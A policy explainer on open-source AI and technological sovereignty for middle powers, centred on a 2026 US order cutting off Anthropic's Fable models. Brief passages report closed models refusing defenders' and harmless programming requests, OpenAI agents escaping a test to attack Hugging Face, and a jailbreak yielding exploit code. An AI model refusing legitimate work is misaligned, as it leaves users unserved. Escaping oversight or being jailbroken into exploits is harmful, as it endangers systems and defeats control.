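# Open-source AI as a national strategy: secure access, economic value and influence over AI safety

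## What do open-source AI and technological sovereignty mean?

Open-source AI is artificial intelligence that its makers let anyone download, run and change. Technological sovereignty is, roughly, a state's ability to obtain and use the technologies it needs as it chooses. Some governments, companies and think tanks now combine the two ideas into a strategy for countries without a leading AI developer.

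The most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, come from a few firms in the United States and China. Other countries mostly rent them. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, uses the term "middle powers" for countries that cannot compete with those two in AI but still aim to influence how it develops. Advocates of an open-source strategy want middle powers to build on openly released models. They expect this to give those countries access that no foreign power can withdraw, a larger share of the economic gains, and a say in how AI is developed and made safe.

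### A rented chatbot and a downloaded one

Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about vaccination in the national language. Such a chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. The model's weights, which are billions of numbers, together determine which fragment is likely to come next. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs enormous quantities of text through it, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights repeatedly so that its predictions become more accurate. Training costs billions of dollars for the most advanced models. It produces a file of weights, which for a model with 30 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

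Inference is running the trained model to get an answer. Each answer costs far less than training, but the cost recurs with every question, and somebody has to own the chips the model runs on.

The ministry's easiest course is API access, which means using the model over the internet on the provider's computers. The ministry opens an account with a foreign developer and receives a digital key. When a citizen types a question, the ministry's website sends it abroad with the key. The developer's computers run the inference and send back an answer, and the developer charges the ministry for it. The developer keeps the weights. This arrangement suits the ministry well in most respects, because it buys no chips and gets improvements as they appear. But the developer can alter the model, raise the price or stop accepting the key, and its own government may be able to order it to do so.

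The ministry can instead download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on servers in the capital. Citizens' questions then stay in the country, and no foreign company controls access to the model. The ministry can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, for instance on several thousand questions and answers that its own doctors have written. But it has to pay for servers, electricity and engineers, and the model will not improve until its staff improve it or download a better one.

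A ministry can also rent an open-weight model instead of running it itself. Anyone may copy such a model, so companies other than its developer can offer it as a service. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, the United States, China and France lead in developing these models, while the largest hosted offerings come from providers in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. A ministry that rents still depends on a supplier, but it can move the same model, with its own fine-tuning, to another host or to its own computers.

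### Degrees of openness

The term "open-source" comes from software, where it refers to source code, the readable instructions from which a program is built. A programmer who has the source code can see how the program works, change it and rebuild it. An engineer can run and adjust an AI model's weights, but cannot tell from them what the model learned from or how its developer trained it. Partly for this reason, the OECD (2025) calls "open-source AI" a misleading legacy term and prefers to speak of degrees of openness: the more components a developer releases, the more easily others can reproduce, modify and use the model. Four degrees are enough for most purposes.

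| Degree | What the developer releases | Example | What the ministry can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing; access is a service | Anthropic's Claude | Send questions and receive answers |
| Open-weight, custom licence | Weights, on terms the developer wrote | Meta's Llama 2 | Run and fine-tune the model, within those terms |
| Open-weight, standard licence | Weights, on widely used terms with few conditions | Mistral's Mixtral | Run, fine-tune and pass on the model for almost any purpose |
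| Fully open | Weights, training code, and the training data or a detailed account of it | AI2's OLMo | All of the above, and also study how the model came about and, with enough computing power, rebuild it |

The best-known definition of open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, a system qualifies if everyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply the materials needed to exercise these freedoms: the parameters, including the weights; the complete code used to train and run the system; and "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

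This definition is hard to meet. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that when volunteers tested it on existing models, OLMo and Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI) passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral did not. Mixtral failed despite its standard open-source licence because it lacks the required training data information and code. These models are now old, and the organisation describes the exercise as a learning step, not a certification, but most models that people call open source today would fail for the same reason.

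Some critics think the definition is too lax because it lets developers withhold training data that cannot lawfully be shared, as long as they describe it. The critics argue that nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without the data itself. The Open Source Initiative replies that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to the small body of material that anyone may republish, and would rule out almost all medical AI. Under its rule, a hospital could read the description of a withheld set of patient records and build a set with the same structure from its own records.

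Open weights are enough for the ministry's daily service. Full openness matters if the ministry wants to know which medical texts shaped the answers, or to be able to produce a successor if the developer stops releasing new versions. Policy writing often blurs this difference. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), the fullest statement of the strategy for middle powers, uses "open-source AI" to mean open-weight models, and "open-source strategy" to also cover the software, data and standards around them.

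### The AI stack

A chatbot needs more than a model. Analysts call everything it needs the AI stack, and describe it as a set of layers, each of which depends on those below. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, divides the stack into many layers. At the bottom are physical inputs: electricity and the minerals used in chips. Above them are the chips, then the networks that carry data and the data centres that house the machines. Next is software, much of it already open source, such as the Linux operating system and PyTorch, a toolkit for building and running models. Then come the data, the model and finally the application. For the ministry, the data include its clinical guidelines and its doctors' sample answers, and the application is the web page where citizens type their questions.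 Skilled people and legal rules matter at every level.

Downloading a model changes the ministry's position in only one layer, since it may still run that model on American-designed chips in a data centre that a foreign company owns. Reda Sadki, who heads a Geneva foundation that trains health workers, made this point to health ministries in *You cannot download a data centre* (2026).

Writing for Brookings, Tanner and colleagues rate China a leader in every layer of the AI stack, the United States in all but physical inputs, and the European Union's member states collectively in all but chips. They nonetheless conclude that self-sufficiency across the stack is infeasible for almost any country, because minerals, chips and cloud services each pass through a few choke points. Brookings takes donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, all of which benefit from interdependence,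 but Chatham House reached the same conclusion and extended it to the United States and China.

### From self-sufficiency to freedom of choice

If nobody can be self-sufficient, "sovereignty" has to mean something weaker, and writers disagree about how much weaker. The strictest definition comes from a Linux Foundation report, which describes sovereign AI as AI developed "with minimal reliance on external actors" (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025, *The Essential Role of Open Source in Sovereign AI*). *Strategically securing technological sovereignty* (2025), from the German research management agency DLR Projektträger, is nearly as demanding. Under its definition, a state should be able to guarantee its access to key technologies at all times and control them along the entire value chain, from research to manufacture and use. A ministry running a foreign model on imported chips falls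 well short of both standards.

Other definitions leave room for trade. Under the definition in Fraunhofer ISI's *Technology sovereignty*, a state may buy critical technologies abroad if it does so "without one-sided structural dependency". The ministry could meet that test by using several suppliers that need its business about as much as it needs them. March and Schieferdecker (2021) argue in *Technological Sovereignty as Ability, not Autarky* that sovereignty, understood as ability rather than self-sufficiency, is compatible with international cooperation. *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad, 2026) describes sovereignty as meaningful choices about technology, free of constraining dependencies. Sadki divides sovereignty into the abilities to choose, to leave and to judge. The ability to judge is easy to overlook, but a ministry that cannot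 test whether a chatbot's medical answers are right is poorly placed to choose a supplier or leave one.

The loosest definition of AI sovereignty is probably also the closest to what governments want. It comes from *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a workshop it held with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026. The memo suggests that "AI sovereignty" is better understood as "AI agency", a country's ability to make and carry out choices in its own interest. On this reading, countries will seek assured access to foreign models and chips, and build some capacity of their own, including modified foreign open models, in case that access fails. Few would choose an open model as their main model, but having one as a backup would reduce the harm from being cut off.

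One weakness of agency as a standard is that it has no threshold, so almost any government could claim to have some. It is more useful to ask what a country's health ministry could still do the day after a supplier withdrew, and for how long. That question fits the definition of AI sovereignty used from here on: a country's practical ability to obtain, adapt, run and govern AI by its own decisions. This is close to the Tony Blair Institute's "sovereign capability". Tanner and colleagues caution that governments also use the language of sovereignty to justify protectionism, surveillance and censorship.

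### The three claims

The case for open models as a national strategy consists of three arguments, and each could fail while the others stand.

The argument about access has four premises:

1. Public services and firms will come to depend on AI.
2. A foreign provider, or its government, can end API access, as the United States showed in June 2026 when it blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model.
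3. Nobody can recall weights that a country has already downloaded.
4. The country can run those weights itself, and they are good enough for the work.

If all four hold, a country that keeps open models and the means to run them cannot lose its AI altogether. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, gave the UN Security Council an example in September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped an internal test and attacked his company's systems. His staff asked closed frontier models for help, but the models refused because their safeguards (the training and filters meant to block harmful uses) could not tell defenders from attackers. The staff instead used a version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as Stanciuc reported in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (2026). Delangue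 told the Council that the greatest risk was "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest. His example involves a model refusing a request rather than a government cutting off access, but in both cases the user depends on a model that someone else controls. He also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, has bought Hugging Face, according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026). The main objection to the argument is that a downloaded model still needs foreign chips and falls further behind the frontier the longer a country has to rely on it.

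The Tony Blair Institute expects most of the gains from AI to come from firms and public bodies adapting models and building them into existing work, rather than from training frontier models. It argues that open models make this work cheaper and keep the results under local control, and it assumes that the country has, or can train, people able to do it. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, endorses the argument in a foreword to the institute's paper. He writes that Ukraine is building its national language model on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Hugging Face (2026) also argues that organisations relying only on closed systems often pay more and have less flexibility. One objection is that a free model is free to everyone, so the profits may go to whoever has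 the scarce things needed to profit from it, such as chips, cloud services and customers.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, supports both arguments with a survey. Of 233 respondents, 89% called open source essential or very important to sovereign AI. This is evidence of what interested organisations believe, not of whether the strategy works. The respondents seem to have had a mild form of sovereignty in mind, since 94% said global collaboration on open-source AI mattered to their organisation.

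The Tony Blair Institute argues that open-source AI can give middle powers influence, because whoever contributes to shared models, tools and tests helps decide how they work. Open projects accept contributions from anywhere, whereas a closed developer decides alone. The institute also argues that countries that agree on common tests can buy AI jointly, which gives large providers a reason to meet their requirements. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) calls for a movement of states around open AI, modelled on the countries that stayed out of the Cold War blocs.

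How this influence would make AI safer is the least developed part of the case. The Tony Blair Institute advises governments not to see shared tests primarily as safety tools, and Stanford's memo notes that debates about sovereignty seldom focus on large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks or engineered diseases. The main objection is that a country's influence over open projects does not extend to the closed frontier developers, and that open release itself weakens control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can strip the safeguards from a published model and that its developer cannot take it back.

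## How can a country lose access to foreign AI?

The argument about access assumes that a foreign supplier, or its government, can cut a country off and might do so. Before June 2026, the evidence for this came mostly from other industries, such as banking and satellite navigation.

### Chokepoints

In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can use an international network to coerce others. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. The firms that run a hub have to obey the law of the state they operate in, so that state can order them to refuse someone service (the "chokepoint effect") or to reveal what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium through which banks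 around the world send payment instructions. When SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, under American and European pressure, Iran lost much of its ability to make and receive international payments.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the data centres that serve them. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. An American firm that hosts a foreign health ministry's chatbot must obey orders from the US government.

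The panopticon effect is also possible, since a government could demand customer records from an AI company for its own purposes. Anthropic, for example, keeps customers' data from its Fable model for 30 days to investigate attempted misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government on releasing frontier models. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to defend computer systems.

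According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards). They had used it to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

The government learned of the report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order did not cover Americans, but it took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older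 models remained available.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the two sides' disagreement over how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it put a working cyberweapon within reach and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order did not keep this ability from foreign users, because the Commerce Department had no power to switch off the Chinese model.

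The US government restored access in stages. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of partners at more than 100, all American institutions. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but only for Mythos. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government, however, when its international partners could use Mythos. Semafor reported that Washington had objected to one earlier recipient, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, because it considered the company too close to China.

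Foreign customers regained access to a slightly different product, on terms Anthropic had worked out with the US government. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also caused the product to refuse harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff to help test them.

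This cut-off was mild. The two models had been out for three days, so few organisations can have depended on them yet, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or its American competitors' models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses still had to stop work midway through a task. A ministry would have had a much harder time if the order had covered every model from every American developer, which the method Washington used would also have allowed.

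### What was new in law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers American export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. It normally publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also notify a single company that it needs a licence by sending an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. These letters are routine, and HSF Kramer (2026) notes that BIS had sent them to Nvidia about chips bound for China.

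Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

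The letter to Anthropic used these powers in a new way, by treating API access as an export. With API access, only questions and answers cross the border, not the weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, so long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS did not yet have it. The letter was also unusually broad. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to Canadians and Germans as much as to Russians.

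Lawyers disagree about whether the order was valid. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face but says it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that it does. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

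These doubts offer a foreign government little protection. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same evening, whereas a court case can take months. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, because a supplier that cut off access to comply with the law had not breached them.

### How allied governments reacted

Two days later, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the Associated Press that the episode was "something that can happen with overreliance on certain models" and that Canada would be making a mistake if it did not build its own capacity and diversify, according to New Space Economy. The European Commission objected mainly to being treated like everyone else. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," said its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The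 order came just as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France that week. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the difference in treatment. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the fact that the US recognized frontier models can be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access on and off, and he promised more money for French AI. He also sought to regain access, and Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes his talks with G7 leaders and technology executives about supplying the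 models through "trusted partners".

Farrell and Newman's theory predicts this kind of response, since a state that has been coerced once has a reason to look for other suppliers. But the search had begun before the directive. Canada had launched a national strategy with a public AI supercomputer on 4 June, and the European Commission had also presented its plans for homegrown AI before the cut-off. Bertuzzi notes that European governments remained divided over how much to pay to reduce their dependence. The directive gave advocates of sovereignty a much stronger example to cite, but it is too early to say whether it has brought them much more funding.

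### Limits by rule and by request

The Biden administration had tried a more systematic approach in its last days. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, among them Canada, France, Germany and Japan, could import advanced AI chips with few restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could get almost none. All other countries received a quota, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) called an unprecedented step. Poland, a member of both NATO and the European Union, was in this middle group.

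The framework also put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered closed models whose training had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced. It did not control open models, as Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* points out. (Whether governments could restrict downloadable weights is a separate matter, taken up in the next section.)

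The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, before its main obligations took effect. It justified the decision by citing the burden on American companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) contrasts that decision with the directive the administration gave Anthropic a year later. An advantage of the framework for allies was that a government could look up its tier and plan accordingly. The June 2026 directive came without published criteria, and countries that would have been in the top tier lost access along with everyone else.

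Washington has also limited access without issuing an order. On 26 June 2026, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report that the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

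The Center, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers, so complying with such requests is voluntary in name only. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but a reasonable one, because the request came two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic. A request is also harder to contest than an order, because there is no formal decision for a foreign customer to challenge.

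### Cut-offs that companies decide

Companies also cut off customers for reasons of their own. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China, where it did not officially offer its services, that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. Chinese competitors quickly offered these developers discounts and help switching services. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by firms from China or another unsupported country from using its services, wherever the company was based. A business in Singapore could therefore lose access because of its shareholders, even if it had broken no rules and moved nothing to China.

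A middle power allied with the United States has little reason to expect a company to single it out in this way. It is much more likely to lose a model because the developer retires it. Developers regularly retire old models to free computing power for new ones. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In that time, the health ministry would have to move its chatbot to a successor and check again that the answers about vaccination are correct. Not every developer guarantees notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users after complaints.

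Prices can also change. In November 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, at four times the price of its predecessor. More recently, prices at the top of its range have fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's price for a million tokens (fragments of text) as $8 for input and $40 for output, a fifth less than Fable 5.1 cost. A supplier could also fail. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the frontier developers financially fragile because these companies have borrowed far ahead of their earnings, but think a buyer would probably take over a failing one.

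A customer can guard against most of these decisions by keeping accounts with two or three American suppliers and testing its service on each. This helps much less if the US government restricts access, because it has authority over all of them.

### Why an ally's assurance may not be believed

The history of satellite navigation suggests why allies of the United States might not rely on an American promise not to cut them off again. The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments had been allied with the United States for half a century but still paid for their own system, Galileo. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and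 conclude that such promises are never fully credible.

A promise of access to AI is easy to make in quiet times, but it matters most in a crisis, when the government that made it has the strongest reasons to break it. By then a different government may be in office, or the same one may have changed its mind. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out to "ensure our allies are building on American technology", but eleven months later the administration cut those allies off from the most advanced American models. Access to AI also requires promises from both the government and the company, because a company cannot contract out of its own country's law and a government cannot easily guarantee that a private firm will keep a product on sale.

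In 2007 the United States offered a stronger assurance about GPS by announcing that its next generation of satellites would lack the equipment for degrading the civilian signal worldwide. Allies would no longer have to trust it not to use that power. The closest equivalent in AI is to give the customer the model's weights. Formal guarantees of access are a weaker alternative, which a later section compares with open models.

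Galileo is only a partial parallel. It is about as accurate as GPS and its satellites last for more than a decade, so it has kept its value as insurance for Europe. A model kept in case the US cuts off access loses value much faster, and replacing it costs money every year.

### Was June 2026 an aberration?

There are good reasons to think it was. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a "supply chain risk" in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose them on other models with similar abilities. The controls lasted 18 days. They worked against the administration's policy of spreading American AI abroad, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry.

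Later events make this explanation less convincing. The quarrel with Anthropic cannot account for the request to OpenAI. In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework for reviewing new models that the June executive order had called for, but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress paper, so the two assessments are not independent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted a government veto over who may use their most advanced systems.

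In November BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It cited the risk that the chips would be diverted, and exempted buyers with headquarters in the United States. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop others from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The five countries are not American adversaries but, like Anthropic's customers in June, they face restrictions because of what someone else might do with the technology.

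American developers need foreign customers, but that gives those customers only limited protection because the US government can order developers to cut off access. The need for customers probably helped to bring Fable back quickly, as Anthropic began working to restore access the day it received the order. But Anthropic still gave up sales of its best models at home and abroad because the law required it to. The government benefits from those sales only indirectly, through taxes and a stronger industry, and it can decide that security is worth the loss. CEPA, a Washington think tank that considers the alarm over Mythos exaggerated, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. If many switch, the next such order will cost the United States more, which gives some protection to the customers who stay.

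Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could also restrict future generations of Chinese models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests.

Commercial pressure therefore makes a long and complete cut-off of American allies unlikely, short of a serious crisis. It has done less to prevent brief or selective restrictions, two of which occurred in June 2026 alone. A middle power that rents its AI should expect to get some of the newest models late or in a restricted form, with little say in when that happens.

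## What can still be taken away after a model has been downloaded?

The US government could cut off access to Fable with one letter because Anthropic controlled the weights. Advocates of open models correctly reply that nobody can recall weights a country has already downloaded. But a lasting service also needs a legal right to use the weights, a channel for copies and updates, and eventually a new version. A company or government can withdraw any of these without touching the downloaded copy.

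### The copy

A model's weights are a file of numbers that doesn't expire or report back to the developer. The programs that usually run it, such as vLLM and llama.cpp, are open source and work without an internet connection. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, NVIDIA's industry letter defending open release, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". On the other side of the policy debate, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the same point.

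Meta and Microsoft have each tried to take back a model that others had already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it almost at once because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded it and soon posted it again.

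These protections apply only to users who hold their own copy of a model. Many users of open models rent them from a hosting company, and others store their files in a foreign company's cloud. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data, and Microsoft restored the service only after the refiner went to court. A health ministry that kept its only copy of a model in a foreign company's cloud could lose access in the same way.

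Keeping a spare copy of a model is cheap. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte per parameter, a copy takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running a model of that size is much harder.

### The legal right to use it

Someone can have a copy of a model without the right to use it commercially, as happened with the first LLaMA. Anyone could find the leaked weights, but Meta's licence allowed only non-commercial research, so a company that built a product on them risked a lawsuit. Microsoft, by contrast, had released WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, so people who had downloaded it could lawfully keep using and sharing it.

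Under Apache 2.0, the developer grants everyone a copyright licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The only termination clause takes away the patent licence from a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. The shorter MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, does not include the word "irrevocable", but lawyers generally treat it as permanent.

Custom licences offer much less protection. Meta wrote its own licence for the Llama models, and the terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, differ from Apache 2.0 on most points that matter to a government.

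| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer end the licence? | Only the patent part, and only if the user sues | Yes, if the user breaches any term; the user must then delete the model |
| Who has no licence? | Nobody | Individuals living in the European Union, companies based there, and firms with over 700 million monthly users unless Meta agrees |
| Which uses does it forbid? | None | Those on Meta's list, which includes military use |

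The European exclusion first appeared in 2024, for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images, when Meta was complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Europeans may use products that others have built on Llama 4, but they may not build their own. A European health ministry is neither an individual nor a company, so its lawyers would have to guess whether the exclusion applies. Its software contractor would clearly have no licence. Meta also decides who gets exceptions. In November 2024 it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, and it later added selected allies.

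Ukraine is building its national model on Google's Gemma family. The terms for Gemma 3 let Google end the licence for a breach and require the user to delete the model and anything derived from it. Google also reserved the right to restrict use that it reasonably believed broke the terms.

Neither company is likely to sue an allied ministry, and a government could ignore a lapsed licence or legislate around it. But lawyers will tell its contractors, banks and hospitals to stop using the model, and a national service needs those organisations. Where a good enough model comes with a standard licence, choosing it avoids the problem at no cost.

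Even an irrevocable licence covers only what the developer had the right to give. Someone else may own material inside the model, and under Apache 2.0 the developer gives no warranty against that. Courts disagree about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training material. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled, in a case against OpenAI, that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained reproductions of them in its parameters. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures used in training. If the Munich view prevails, a rights holder could sue anyone in Germany who runs a model that has memorised their work, whatever licence came with it.

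### Why American export law does not reach published weights

The US Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most technology and software that is already "published". Material counts as published once anyone can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough. A Brazilian engineer who downloads an openly published model therefore needs no US export licence, and neither does a colleague in Kenya who gets a copy from that engineer.

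The Biden administration's framework followed this principle by not restricting published weights. Since the Trump administration rescinded it, the US government has had no legal tool for controlling model weights, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). That claim is fair for weights already on the internet, but less certain for those an American company has not yet released, because the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it would stretch its powers over a single company's models. Nobody has tested whether a similar letter could stop a planned open release.

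The closest precedent is the fight over encryption in the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The government applied the export rules to software on disks but, in practice, not to books, so volunteers in Europe could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

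Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised and argued that requiring a licence violated the First Amendment. A district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and a federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government changed its rules to let people post encryption source code online if they notified the authorities.

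This history helps the case for open models in one respect, because a powerful state failed to contain software that foreigners already had and could also write for themselves. The legal side of it applies less well to model weights. Programmers communicate through source code, but nobody reads a trillion weights, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The exclusion for published material is also a regulation, so the department can amend it. It did so in 2020 for files that let a machine produce a gun, which remain controlled even when posted online.

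The First Amendment may protect an American developer who wants to publish a model, but it gives foreign users no rights of their own, and a foreign government cannot use it to make a developer publish.

### The channel

Most open models reach their users through Hugging Face, and most of the software used with them through GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Both are American companies and must obey American sanctions. Even Chinese developers rely on them. Moonshot, for example, uploaded Kimi K3 to Hugging Face.

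In July 2019 GitHub restricted developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. It closed their private repositories and paid accounts, in some cases without warning, so people could no longer reach their own unpublished code. Public repositories stayed open to them. In January 2021 GitHub restored full service in Iran after getting a licence from the US government.

An American ally is in a very different position from Iran, but the case shows what happens when a host cuts users off. Iranian users lost access to the platform and anything they had stored only there, but kept their other copies. A country can prepare by mirroring, which means keeping its own up-to-date copies of the models and software it uses. China already does this on a large scale. Hugging Face has been inaccessible there since 2023, and Chinese developers use domestic sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope,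 which is also open to foreigners.

Some open projects have moved to a neutral country instead. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for designing processors, announced in 2019 that it would leave the United States for Switzerland, and completed the move in 2020. Members worried that American trade policy might restrict the standard, although nobody had done so. The move protected the organisation but not the work of its American members, because they must obey American law wherever the foundation is registered. In 2023 members of Congress urged the government to restrict American companies' cooperation with China on RISC-V.

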